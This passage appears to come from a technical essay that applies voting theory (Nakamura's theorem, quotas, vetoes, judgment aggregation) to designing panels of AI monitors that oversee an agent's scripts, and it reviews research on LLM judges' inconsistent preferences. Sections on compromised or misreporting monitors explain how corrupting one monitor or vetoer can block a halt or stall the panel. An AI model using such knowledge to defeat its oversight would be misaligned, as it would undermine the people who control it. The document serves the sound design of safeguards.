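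Muto connects Nakamura's condition to another idea of stability, the *stable set*, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced. A stable set is a group of verdicts in which no member beats another and every verdict outside the group loses to some member. It can include verdicts outside the core. In the example that moved from halt to release, release beats edit and edit beats halt, but neither release nor halt beats the other. The core therefore contains only release, while the stable set contains both release and halt. Muto proves that every profile has exactly one stable set if and only if every profile has a nonempty core.

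Stable sets extend the guarantee very little where the core is empty. In the profile with five rotated rankings, each verdict beats only its neighbour on the circle, so a stable set would have to contain alternate verdicts around the circle, which is impossible with five. With four verdicts, there are two ways to do it. Four monitors with a quota of three and rotated rankings of release, edit, escalate and halt have the stable sets {release, escalate} and {edit, halt}, and the definition doesn't favour either. For proper rules without a vetoer, Muto shows that a stable set is guaranteed to exist only if the number of verdicts is less than the Nakamura number, or equal to it and even. Using stable sets instead of the core therefore lets a panel add at most one verdict to its list without losing the guarantee.

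### What happens at the threshold and above it

When the number of possible verdicts reaches the Nakamura number, a stable verdict is no longer guaranteed, but most profiles may still have one. For five monitors with a quota of four and five verdicts, we can count the profiles that have none. Any cycle in the panel's preferences must include all five verdicts, and at most one monitor can dissent from each of its five steps. Every monitor must dissent from at least one step, or its own preferences would be cyclic. So each monitor dissents from exactly one step, and no two dissent from the same one. The monitors' rankings must therefore be the five rotations of a single cyclic order.

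There are 24 ways to arrange five verdicts in a circle and 120 ways to distribute the resulting rankings among the monitors, which makes 2,880 failing profiles. If every monitor ranks the verdicts without ties, there are 120⁵ possible profiles, or about 25 billion, so about one in 8.6 million fails. This fraction is not the probability that a real panel would fail, because its members don't rank verdicts at random.

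When the number of verdicts equals the Nakamura number, any cycle includes every verdict, so the core is empty. With more verdicts, a cycle and a stable verdict can exist together, as they did when the three-monitor majority panel gained "escalate" as a fourth verdict. A designer who finds a cycle in a longer list should therefore still check whether a verdict outside it is stable.

### Testing the premises

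**Nakamura's theorem assumes that the winning coalitions describe the whole rule.** Suppose a human decides between any two verdicts, and three AI monitors decide by majority when the human is indifferent. Only coalitions that include the human can get their way whatever everyone else prefers, so these are the winning coalitions. They give the human a veto and make the Nakamura number infinite, but they don't describe what happens when the human is indifferent. If the human is indifferent among release, edit and halt, and the monitors have the rankings from the customer records case, the panel cycles. Ferejohn and Fishburn (1977), in *Representations of Binary Decision Rules by Generalized Decisiveness Structures*, trace problems in the theory of voting to an inadequate notion of which coalitions have power, and they propose a more general one. For a panel, the simplest fix is to treat the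 human's indifference as a refusal to change the verdict.

**The number of verdicts is finite.** A finite panel without a vetoer has a Nakamura number of at most n, which already rules out an infinite list of verdicts. Finiteness therefore matters as a separate condition only when there is a vetoer. Suppose the panel must decide unanimously how many hours to hold the script, with no upper limit. If every monitor always prefers a longer delay, then 25 hours beats 24, 26 beats 25, and so on, so no verdict is stable. Kumabe and Mihara use an endless sequence of this kind to prove that finiteness is necessary. No verdict is stable in this example because the monitors have no first choice. If one vetoer's favourite were 24 hours, that verdict would be stable. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* shows that if every monitor has a best verdict on the list, the theorem holds without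 requiring a finite list or even acyclic preferences.

**Every profile is possible.** A designer may have reason to think that some combinations of rankings will never occur. This makes a longer list safe only if those combinations include every profile that produces an empty core. Requiring each monitor's ranking to be more orderly doesn't exclude these profiles, because the rotated rankings are already complete, strict and consistent. It would help if all monitors judged the verdicts by severity alone, from release through edit to halt, each preferring verdicts closer to its favourite level. No monitor would then rank edit last, as monitor 3 did in the customer records case.

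**The list of verdicts is fixed.** Adding a single verdict can remove the only stable one. If "delay" is deleted from the five rotated rankings, monitors 3 and 4 both rank escalate first. At most three monitors can then prefer any other verdict to escalate, so it is stable. It is the only stable verdict, because escalate beats halt, halt beats release, and release beats edit. Restoring "delay" without changing how any monitor ranks the other four verdicts makes escalate unstable, because monitors 1, 2, 3 and 5 prefer delay to it. Edit beats delay by four votes to one, and the other three verdicts still lose as before, so no verdict is stable.

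An option can thus change the outcome without winning. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton prove that under every non-dictatorial voting procedure that respects unanimity, some candidate can affect the outcome of an election by entering or leaving the race, even when that candidate doesn't win. In a panel, a monitor might be able to add options by proposing amendments, or the agent under review might do so by submitting a modified script.

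*Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* recommends a sequence that suits such a panel: fix the list, then ask the members for their preferences over it, then choose. Once the list is fixed, the designer knows whether a stable verdict is guaranteed, even before any monitor has seen the case. The sequence also allows for monitors whose ranking of two verdicts depends on what else is on the list, if the panel asks them again whenever the list changes.

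Free-form edits make it hard to limit the number of possible verdicts, because each different edit of a script is a separate verdict. A panel of nine monitors with a quota of eight has a Nakamura number of nine, so it is guaranteed a stable verdict only when there are at most eight to choose from. These could be release, escalate, halt and five edits. Adding a sixth edit would bring the total to nine, and the panel would lose the guarantee.

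## Unequal quotas, vetoes and the price of stability

The rules so far require the same number of votes for every change of verdict. An oversight panel may need different quotas for different changes. Releasing a script that deletes records can do permanent damage, while halting it usually only causes a delay, so a designer might let three monitors out of five halt a job but require all five to release it.

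Ishikawa and Nakamura extended Nakamura's theorem to such rules. In their version, each verdict has its own list of coalitions that can impose it, and verdict x beats verdict y if all the members of some coalition on x's list prefer x to y. The full panel can impose any verdict, and the empty coalition can't impose any. If the number of verdicts is finite, a stable verdict exists for every profile if and only if, whenever we choose one coalition from each verdict's list, some monitor belongs to all of them.

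The proof hardly changes. Each step of a cycle leads to a different verdict, so we can take one coalition from each verdict's list, and a monitor that belonged to all of these coalitions would have cyclic preferences. Conversely, if some choice of coalitions has no common member, every monitor is outside the coalition chosen for at least one verdict. If each monitor ranks that verdict last, using rotated rankings like those in Nakamura's proof, the panel cycles through the whole list.

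### A quota for each verdict

When all votes count equally, the condition becomes a sum. Ishikawa and Nakamura credit this version to a 1978 paper by Polishchuk. If moving to verdict x takes h(x) votes, a stable verdict exists for every profile exactly when

the sum of n − h(x) over all the verdicts is less than n.

n − h(x) is the largest number of monitors that the panel can outvote when it moves to x. If these numbers add up to less than n, the outvoted groups can't together include every monitor, so at least one monitor belongs to every coalition. If they add up to n or more, we can choose outvoted groups that do include every monitor. When all m verdicts have the same quota q, the sum is m(n − q), which is less than n if m < n/(n − q). This is Nakamura's condition.

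A designer can treat n − 1 as a budget of outvoted monitors to divide among the verdicts. Five monitors have a budget of four:

| Votes to release | Votes to edit | Votes to escalate | Votes to halt | Sum of n − h(x) | Stable verdict guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | yes |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | yes |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | yes |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | no |

The second row makes halting easier than an equal quota of four does, in exchange for making release harder. The third row lets any one monitor trigger an emergency stop. This uses the whole budget, so every other verdict must be unanimous.

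The last row differs from the second by a single vote on release, and that is enough to lose the guarantee. Suppose the monitors have these rankings, which are all rotations of the same order:

| | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 | Monitor 3 | Monitors 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | edit | escalate | halt | release |
| Second choice | escalate | halt | release | edit |
| Third choice | halt | release | edit | escalate |
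| Fourth choice | release | edit | escalate | halt |

Every verdict now loses to another:

| Change of verdict | For | Against | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| from edit to release | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 4 |
| from escalate to edit | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 4 |
| from halt to escalate | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 |
| from release to halt | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 3 |

If release again needs five votes, monitor 1 can block the change from edit to release. Edit is then stable, because only one monitor prefers escalate to it and only two prefer halt.

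Unequal quotas also help with free-form edits. A verdict that requires unanimity uses none of the budget, so a panel can add any finite number of such verdicts. For example, nine monitors with a quota of eight can safely choose among eight verdicts, and they can add more edits to those eight if each new one needs all nine votes.

Polishchuk's condition assumes that the quota depends only on the verdict the panel is moving to. In some rules it might also depend on the current verdict, for example if halting a running job takes more votes than halting one that hasn't started. A designer can then find the lowest quota for moving to each verdict and apply the condition to those quotas. If the sum is less than n, the actual rule is safe too, because raising quotas can only remove cases where one verdict beats another. If the sum is n or more, the test doesn't show whether the actual rule is safe.

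### Blocking minorities

High quotas prevent cycles by giving small groups the power to stop changes. If a motion needs the votes of q out of n monitors, any n − q + 1 monitors can block it. A quota that rules out cycles among m verdicts must exceed n(m − 1)/m, so any group of n/m monitors, rounded up, can block a motion.

In a panel of twelve that uses the lowest safe quota, six monitors can block a change when there are two possible verdicts. The number needed to block falls to four with three verdicts, three with four verdicts, and two with six verdicts. With twelve verdicts, each monitor has a veto. Alexander Hamilton objected to such rules in The Federalist 22, arguing that they tend to "subject the sense of the greater number to that of the lesser".

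A blocking minority can keep in place whichever verdict is in force when the panel starts. If a script needs the panel's approval to run, the minority can hold it back, but if the script runs until the panel stops it, a minority of the same size can keep it running. Designers who raise the quota for safety should therefore check which starting verdict the higher quota protects.

Only a dictatorship can both prevent deadlock and guarantee a stable choice among three or more verdicts. *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* derives this result from its classification of rules. A strong rule prevents deadlock by ensuring that one side of every division wins. If no member has a veto, such a rule guarantees stability for at most two verdicts. If a member does have a veto, the rest of the panel can't win without that member, so the vetoer must win alone and is therefore a dictator.

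Unanimity is the strictest equal quota. A verdict is in its core unless all the monitors prefer the same alternative to it. This can leave too many stable verdicts to be useful. In the customer records case, the three monitors disagree about every pair of verdicts, so release, edit and halt are all stable, and the panel stays with whichever it starts from.

Chen and Ordeshook (1998), in *Veto games*, examine this problem in a model of a committee whose members take turns proposing policies and can each veto any change. They describe the usual dilemma as one between tyranny and deadlock. If some change would benefit every member, the model has an equilibrium in which they accept the first proposal, after which no further change would benefit everyone. But once no such change is available, the current policy can last forever, however unfair it is. Early proposers have an advantage when members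 take turns in a fixed order, but not when the proposer is chosen at random.

### Unanimity in the laboratory

Experiments with human committees show that how much a unanimity rule harms their decisions depends heavily on how members can express disagreement. *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) reports 48 sessions with 18 subjects each. A computer secretly chose a red or a blue jar, and each member of a group of nine saw one ball drawn from it. In the main setting, 70% of the balls matched the colour of their jar. The members then voted on the jar's colour without discussion, and all of them earned more if the group was right.

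Under unanimity, the group chose blue only if everyone voted for it. In the last 25 of 50 rounds, groups using this rule were wrong 38.3% of the time, compared with 12.3% for groups using majority rule. Most of the additional mistakes were failures to choose blue when it was correct. Subjects who had seen a red ball voted against blue 47% of the time, about twice as often as the theory of strategic voting predicted. Under that theory, they should often vote for blue despite seeing a red ball, because their vote affects the result only if the other eight members all vote for blue, and those members have then probably seen mostly blue balls.

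Bouton and colleagues also tested majority rule with a veto. Members could vote for blue or red, or veto blue, and the group chose blue if it won a majority and nobody vetoed it. These groups were wrong only 12.7% of the time. Nakamura's theorem doesn't distinguish this rule from unanimity, because under both, any member can block a change to blue and only the full group can guarantee it. Yet groups made three times as many mistakes under unanimity, where a member with weak evidence against blue couldn't express it without blocking blue.

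The result was different when the blue jar held 99% blue balls and the red jar held 30% red balls. A single red ball was then such strong evidence for the red jar that the group should have chosen red whatever the other members had seen. Groups were wrong 10.0% of the time under unanimity, 13.3% under majority rule with a veto, and 29.3% under plain majority rule. The difference between the first two rates was not statistically significant. These results favour giving monitors both an ordinary vote against release and a veto, with instructions to use the veto only for evidence that would settle the case by itself.

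Unanimity can also cause delays, which are sometimes worthwhile. In Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2023), *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, committees of three divided a sum of money that started at $24. If they didn't agree, they had a 20% chance of getting nothing and an 80% chance of going on to another round, in which the sum was equally likely to be $24 or a larger amount. When the larger amount was $48, committees passed up the small sum 80% of the time under unanimity and 54% under majority rule. When it was $96, the figures were 95% and 73%.

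In an earlier version of the paper, Agranov and colleagues (2020), 288 subjects took part. When committees could distribute up to $96, they distributed an average of $56.25 under unanimity and $47.13 under majority rule. When the maximum was $48, the two averages were almost the same. Under unanimity, a single vote caused 49% of the rejections of proposals to divide the small sum in the $48 version and 77% in the $96 version. This supports giving individual monitors the power to prevent a hasty release, but only where waiting can gain something. The 2023 paper notes that in earlier experiments with a fixed sum, unanimity could cause more wasteful delays than majority rule.

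Another argument for unanimity is that it encourages honesty. Breitmoser and Valasek (2017) study committees whose members face consequences for how they voted as well as for the group's decision. Under majority rule, a member's vote often doesn't change the result, so members can vote as suits them personally and leave the correct decision to others. When everyone must agree, each member shares the responsibility. In their experiment, subjects communicated more truthfully under unanimity, as the theory predicted.

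People nevertheless avoid unanimity when votes are expensive. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1962 that a higher quota reduces the harm a decision does to members who oppose it but makes agreement harder to reach, and that a group should weigh these two effects. Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, let 17 groups of five choose their own quota in each of nine rounds. The groups were choosing a point on a grid, and members lost money according to its distance from their own ideal points. Each vote the proposer collected also cost the group between 50 cents and $2. No group ever chose unanimity. Subjects asked for an average quota of 3.7 votes when votes were cheapest and distance was most costly, and about 2.2 when votes were most expensive and distance was least costly.

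Collecting another vote from an AI monitor usually takes little effort, while a bad release can do great harm. Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning therefore supports higher quotas for monitors than for most human committees, provided that the monitors can agree without long negotiations.

Hoffer and Niederjohn also summarise older experiments that test the core more directly. Laing and Slotznick (1991) found that the core predicted committee decisions under unanimity better than two rival theories, although several results differed substantially from its predictions when the starting point was not in equilibrium. Dougherty and colleagues (2014) found that groups using majority rule were more likely than those using unanimity to end with a decision that they could not improve for everyone. Unanimity prevents a group from moving to something worse for any member, but it can also leave the group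 stuck with a poor starting point.

### Giving one member a veto

Giving one panel member a veto guarantees a stable verdict without requiring everyone else to agree, and monitors can still propose any finite number of edits. If a human holds the veto, the panel can't change a verdict without human consent.

A veto also helps if monitors look ahead instead of comparing only the two verdicts before them. In a model by Anesi and Duggan (2015), in *Dynamic Bargaining and External Stability with Veto Players*, a randomly chosen member proposes a change in each round, and the result becomes the starting point for the next. They prove that the group eventually settles on one option and stays there if m(m − 1) is smaller than the Nakamura number, where m is the number of options. This condition is sufficient but much stricter than Nakamura's. With four verdicts, the number must exceed 12 instead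 of 4, so a panel without a vetoer would need at least thirteen monitors to meet the condition. A panel of any size with a vetoer meets it for any finite list of verdicts. Anesi and Duggan also give an example without a vetoer, in which three members under majority rule cycle through three options forever, with a two-thirds chance of moving on in each round.

The veto provides this guarantee only if it covers every verdict, including a halt. Many designers would rather require a human's consent to release a script but let the monitors halt it on their own. Suppose a human joins monitors 1, 2 and 3 from the example with four verdicts, and ranks the verdicts as monitors 4 and 5 did: release, edit, escalate, halt. Release, edit and escalate (here, to someone more senior) each need the human and two monitors, but the three monitors can impose a halt without the human. The panel then cycles: release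 beats edit with the support of the human and monitors 2 and 3, edit beats escalate with the human and monitors 1 and 3, escalate beats halt with the human and monitors 1 and 2, and halt beats release with all three monitors.

If halting also requires the human's consent, release becomes stable, even though all three monitors would rather halt the job. The designer gets this stability by giving up the monitors' power to stop a job that a human has approved.

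The main argument against a veto is that the vetoer's favorite verdict is stable even if every other member thinks it is the worst one on the list. A mistaken vetoer can therefore keep a mistaken verdict in place, and this applies to human vetoers too. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its permission prompts, and a vetoer who ranked release first that often would make release stable almost every time, whatever the monitors had found.

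Bargaining can increase the vetoer's advantage. In *Voting And Vetoing*, Winter (1994) shows that in every equilibrium of his model, members without a veto get none of the benefits of the committee's decision. He studies two ways to limit this power: setting a deadline for the negotiations and adding members without a veto.

Anesi and Duggan give an example in which members without a veto abandon their favourite option even though it is in the core. Two of the four members have a veto, and a change needs both of them and at least one of the others. The option in force is the first choice of the two members without a veto. It is the vetoers' last choice, but they can't replace it without another vote. In the equilibrium that Anesi and Duggan describe, both of the other members vote for the vetoers' favourite, which is their own third choice, because each wants to avoid a one-in-four chance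 that the next round will bring the option it likes least. An option in the core is safe if members only compare two options at a time, but it may not be if they also consider what could happen in later rounds.

Laboratory evidence is consistent with this. Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, found that committees with a veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus than committees without one. Members without a veto were substantially more willing to compromise than those with one, and having a veto greatly increased a proposer's power.

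A more trustworthy vetoer is less likely to keep a wrong verdict in place, but the panel still can't change its verdict when that member is unavailable. Requiring two vetoers to consent prevents either from approving a change alone, but it also lets either block one. A veto is therefore easiest to justify when the starting verdict is harmless, such as keeping the script on hold, because a mistaken or absent vetoer can then do little damage beyond delay.

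### Faulty or compromised monitors

Nakamura's theorem covers every profile, including those where an attacker has chosen some of the monitors' rankings. A compromised monitor with acyclic preferences therefore can't empty the core of a safe panel, but it can help block a good verdict or pass a bad one.

Suppose f monitors are compromised and the designer wants the rest to be able to make any change they agree on. Every quota must then be at most n − f, so each of the m verdicts uses at least f of the budget of n − 1, and n must be greater than mf. With four verdicts, a panel needs at least five monitors to withstand one compromised member in this way, nine to withstand two, and thirteen to withstand three. The corresponding quotas are four, seven and ten.

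Unequal quotas allow a smaller panel to protect the most important change. With five monitors and quotas of five for release, four for edit and escalate, and three for halt, two compromised monitors can't prevent the other three from halting a job, and they can't get a job released while any honest monitor objects. However, an attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working needs to compromise just one monitor, because any monitor can block every release. Under a rule with one vetoer, compromising that member is enough to prevent a halt, however many honest monitors the panel has.

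Monitors with cyclic preferences are a different problem, because they can support every step of a cycle. To allow for f of them, the sum of n − h(x) should be less than n − f instead of n. More than f monitors must then belong to all the coalitions in any cycle, so at least one of them has acyclic preferences. That monitor cannot support every step, so no cycle can occur.

The five-monitor panel with quotas of five, four, four and three doesn't meet this stricter condition with even one such monitor. Suppose monitor 1 in the earlier profile now prefers release to edit, but still prefers edit to escalate, escalate to halt, and halt to release. Release then beats edit by five votes to none, and the other three changes still pass, so the core is empty. Raising the quota for a halt from three to four would restore the guarantee with one inconsistent monitor, but two monitors could then block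 a halt.

### Sharing the power to veto

A panel can give each group a limited number of vetoes based on its size, instead of giving one member a veto over everything. The *proportional veto core*, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, works this way. *Computing the Proportional Veto Core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2021) defines it for n voters and m options. A group of t voters can veto ⌈mt/n⌉ − 1 options. The group blocks an option if all its members prefer every alternative in some set to that option, and the group has enough vetoes to strike out everything outside the set. The core consists of the options that no group blocks.

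With five monitors and four verdicts, a single monitor can't strike out any verdict. Two monitors can strike out one, three can strike out two, and four or five can strike out three, which lets them choose the result. A group needs more than n(m − 1)/m members to choose the result, the same threshold that makes an equal quota safe. Every verdict in the proportional veto core is therefore also stable under the lowest safe quota. Unlike the quota, the proportional veto also gives smaller groups some power.

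For example, suppose three of five monitors rank release first, edit second and halt last, while the other two rank edit first, halt second and release last. The lowest safe quota for three verdicts is four votes, which makes both release and edit stable, because only three monitors prefer release to edit and only two prefer edit to release. The proportional veto core contains only edit, because the two monitors who rank release last can strike it out, and all five prefer edit to halt. The three monitors who prefer release can't impose it, because they can strike out only one of the other two verdicts.

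Ianovski and Kondratev use a profile with the same proportions to explain when this kind of rule is appropriate. The majority's favourite may be the better choice for president, but it is a poor choice for settling an armed conflict if a large minority finds it unacceptable. A panel of monitors resembles the second case when the minority objects that an action would do irreversible damage. The majority's opinion deserves more weight when the minority objects only that another edit would be neater.

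Moulin proved that the proportional veto core is never empty, whatever the number of options. This is consistent with Nakamura's theorem because each group's voting power changes with the number of options. As options are added, a group needs a larger share of the panel to choose the result alone, and once there are at least as many options as voters, only the whole panel can choose it. Moulin also showed that any rule that gives groups more vetoes than the proportional rule does, based on size alone, will sometimes let them block every option.

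Checking every possible group is the obvious way to calculate the proportional veto core, but it soon becomes impractical as the electorate grows. Ianovski and Kondratev found a method whose running time is polynomial in the number of voters and options. Either method is practical for a panel of five monitors, which has just 31 nonempty groups.

The proportional veto core often leaves a panel with more than one verdict. In simulations by Ianovski and Kondratev with five voters, four options and random rankings, it contained 47% of the options on average. Moulin proposed a procedure for choosing one of them in which voters take turns striking out options, but the result can depend on the order of the turns. The proportional veto core also treats all verdicts alike. Two monitors out of five can strike out the verdict they both rank last, whether it is halt or release, so a panel that needs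 halting to be easier than releasing would still need unequal quotas.

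## Whether AI monitors are voters of the kind the theorem assumes

Nakamura's theorem is about members who prefer some verdicts to others. An AI monitor returns text, and the panel's software has to turn that text into votes. Whether the theorem applies depends on what the monitors are asked for and how the software combines their answers.

| What each monitor returns | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|
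| A ranking of all the verdicts | Yes |
| A choice between each pair of verdicts | Yes, if at least one verdict never loses a comparison |
| A yes-or-no flag on one question | Yes, and any proper rule is safe |
| Yes-or-no flags on linked questions | No, but a similar condition does |
| A score for each verdict | Yes, if the software turns the scores into rankings and counts votes; no, if it averages them |

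The simplest case is a monitor that ranks all the verdicts in one reply. It meets the theorem's assumption even if it orders them at random, because a ranked list can't contain a cycle. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses random shuffling to show that rankings can be free of cycles and still differ between runs. In its experiments, three small open-weight models decided, pair by pair, which homeless households or emergency patients should come first. The Llama model had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but the Qwen model's rankings agreed best from one run to the next. The theorem requires only freedom from cycles, so if a monitor's rankings vary between runs, the panel may reach different stable verdicts on the same script.

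A flag on a single question, such as whether to block an action, gives the panel only two possible verdicts. Every proper rule has a Nakamura number of at least 3, so a choice between two verdicts can't produce a cycle.

### Flags on linked questions

Flags can still contradict one another when a panel votes on several connected questions. Suppose the policy is to block an action if and only if it is both harmful and unauthorised. Three monitors answer three questions, and each of them follows the policy:

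| | Harmful? | Unauthorised? | Block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Monitor 2 | yes | no | no |
| Monitor 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

By majority, the action is harmful and unauthorised, but the panel doesn't block it. This problem is known as the discursive dilemma.

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, work out which quotas prevent it. They look at minimal inconsistent sets, which are sets of answers that can't all be right together but could be if we dropped any one of them. "Harmful, unauthorised, don't block" is such a set. If the panel accepts answer p when at least m(p) of its n monitors give it, the accepted answers are consistent for every profile exactly when, for every minimal inconsistent set,

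the sum of n − m(p) over the answers in the set is less than n.

This has the same form as Polishchuk's condition for quotas that differ between verdicts. The same proof works, except that the impossible monitor now accepts a whole inconsistent set instead of having cyclic preferences.

Polishchuk's condition uses one sum over the whole list of verdicts, while linked questions need a separate sum for each inconsistent set. Cycles are a special case because the judgments "release is better than edit", "edit is better than halt" and "halt is better than release" form a minimal inconsistent set of three. Dietrich and List derive Ferejohn and Grether's condition for equal quotas from their own condition.

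In the example, a majority quota allows one dissenter on each of the three answers. That adds up to three dissenters, which is too many for a panel of three, so a quota that is the same for every answer would have to require unanimity. With five monitors, a quota of four votes would be enough, but the panel could then leave questions open. Suppose three monitors answer yes to everything, a fourth finds the action only harmful, and a fifth finds it only unauthorised. "Harmful" and "unauthorised" then get four votes each, but "block" gets three, one short of the quota, so the panel accepts both grounds for blocking without deciding whether to block.

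Requiring an answer to every question leaves only one possible set of quotas. On a panel of n monitors, let h, u and b be the votes needed for "harmful", "unauthorised" and "block". For exactly one answer to each question to pass, the opposite answers must need n + 1 − h, n + 1 − u and n + 1 − b votes. The panel must not accept "block" together with "not harmful" or "authorised", so b must be at least as large as h and u. Ruling out "harmful, unauthorised, don't block" requires h + u to be at least n + b. These conditions force all three quotas to equal n, so a single monitor can prevent any block. If the policy is instead to block an action that is harmful *or* unauthorised, the same argument with yes and no exchanged shows that a single monitor can impose a block.

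The panel can avoid the contradiction by voting only on harm and authorisation and letting the software apply the policy. In the example, this would block the action, whereas a direct vote on blocking would let it through. Dietrich and List prove that when earlier answers settle later ones, the order of the questions can reverse an answer unless the quotas meet a consistency condition. A monitor can also gain by misreporting its judgement. Monitor 2 opposes the block and could prevent it by answering that the action isn't harmful.

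### Averaged scores

A panel can also ask each monitor to score every verdict and then choose the one with the highest average. Averages can't cycle, however many verdicts there are, because they are numbers. The following scores, out of 10, match the monitors' rankings in the customer records case, which left majority rule without a stable verdict:

| | Release | Edit | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
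| Monitor 2 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Monitor 3 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Average | 5.3 | 6.0 | 5.7 |

Edit wins. This doesn't contradict Nakamura's theorem, because averaging isn't a rule of winning coalitions. The result depends on the size of the differences between scores, as well as on who prefers what. Monitors 1 and 3 both score release above edit, but monitor 2's preference for edit is strong enough to outweigh them. If monitor 3 gave halt 10 points instead of 8, halt would win, even though no monitor's ranking would change.

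The monitors' rankings still conflict. Monitors 1 and 3 could make release win by giving it 10 points and edit none. Monitors 2 and 3 could then do the same for halt, and monitors 1 and 2 for edit. Averaging therefore produces a stable verdict only if monitors don't adjust their scores to get the result they prefer.

It also assumes that a point means the same thing for every monitor. If monitor 2 halved all its scores, release would win. Adding the same number of points to all of one monitor's scores would not change the result, since every verdict would gain equally. The result depends on the gaps between a monitor's scores, and the size of those gaps may reflect the model's habits more than the case.

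One extreme score can outweigh several moderate ones. Suppose four monitors give release 7 points and halt 6, while a fifth gives release 0 and halt 10. Halt wins with an average of 6.8 to 5.6. This is useful if the fifth monitor has found a danger that the others missed, but it also means one faulty or compromised monitor can override the rest. Using the median would protect the panel from a single extreme score, and rankings by median can't cycle either. But medians still need comparable scales, and in the table above they would select halt instead of edit.

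A model's scores often conflict with its own direct comparisons. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had models score answers and compare them in pairs. When the answers clearly differed in quality, the two methods agreed 78% of the time for GPT-5-Chat and 69% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. When the answers were close, agreement fell to 42% and 33%. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, found that Llama-3.1-70B's scores conflicted with its comparisons for 23% of pairs, which they attribute to the five-point scale giving the same score to answers of different quality. Using a finer scale and averaging the scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, reduced the figure to 15%.

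Scores can also be imprecise. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, calculated how wide a range around a model's score had to be to contain the average human score, rounded to a whole number, at least 90% of the time. On a five-point scale, the range covered about three points when models scored a summary's relevance and nearly the whole scale for its fluency. Averaging such scores always produces a winner, but a small lead may mean very little.

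### Cycles in pairwise choices

When a monitor compares verdicts in pairs, its choices can form a contradictory cycle, such as release over edit, edit over halt, and halt over release. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from language-model judges, which read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A judge that compared three answers by tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible results are cycles.

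*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two older models as judges of answers to a varied set of instructions. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and the results were averaged. GPT-4-Turbo's choices among three answers were intransitive in 4.0% of cases when the answers came from models of clearly different ability, and in 8.5% when the models were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 21% and 23% in every condition, not much better than tossing coins. Asking the judge to reason step by step, or letting it declare ties, made the problem worse.

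Rates in later studies vary widely. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of long answers to questions, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Wang and colleagues report violations in 15.2% of the small sets of answers that Llama-3.1-70B compared, but most of these involve ties. For example, a judge may rate A equal to B and B equal to C but prefer A to C. Nakamura's theorem allows this because it requires only that each voter's strict preferences contain no cycles, so the 15.2% figure overstates the problem for a panel.

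A model that rarely cycles on average can also cycle often on particular documents. Gupta and Kumar had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed a cycle. Yet between a third and two-thirds of the documents had at least one cycle, depending on the model and the criterion, and in the worst case 30% of a document's triples formed cycles. Eight summaries make 56 triples and four verdicts make only four, so a monitor choosing from a short list has fewer chances to cycle. Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that a monitor is more likely to cycle among several similar edits than among release, escalate and halt.

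Larger models may be more consistent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) measured models' preferences over outcomes and found that the probability of a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models. None of these studies asked models to compare verdicts on an agent's action, so their rates are only a rough guide for monitors.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models repeatedly compare pairs of jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and isotopes' half-lives. Random noise around a single ranking, the usual explanation for cycles, could not account for the cycles in the models' choices, even when the wording and the order of the options were fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. For the moral dilemmas, the estimated number of rankings ranged from one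 for Gemma 4 31B to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

If this explanation is right, a single monitor can produce a cycle in the same way a group of voters can. Suppose each reply follows one of the three rankings in the customer records case, chosen at random. Two-thirds of the replies would then rank release above edit, two-thirds edit above halt, and two-thirds halt above release. Asking each question many times and taking the most common answer would make the cycle more certain instead of removing it. Asking for a complete ranking in a single reply would avoid the cycle.

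### Answers that depend on the order of the options

A model may also choose differently when the same two options appear in the opposite order. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built 1,858 pairs of designs for machine-learning experiments, planted a flaw in one design of each pair, and asked models to pick the sounder one. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single presentations but in both orders for only 43% of pairs, so its choice changed with the order for about 46% of pairs. The strongest models, Opus 5 and Fable 5, were right in 86–88% of single presentations and in both orders for 78–79% of pairs, so their choices changed for roughly one pair in six.

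The benchmark leaves out pairs that some models solved easily, so these rates are probably higher than for ordinary comparisons. Failure to notice the flaw is at most part of the problem. When Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time.

An AI judge's choice can depend on the order of the options, and repeating the question in the same order doesn't reveal this. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested four small open-weight judges with randomness turned off. Swapping the options changed 32% to 50% of the choices on one benchmark and 17% to 38% on another. Repeating 100 of the comparisons in the original order changed none of the choices.

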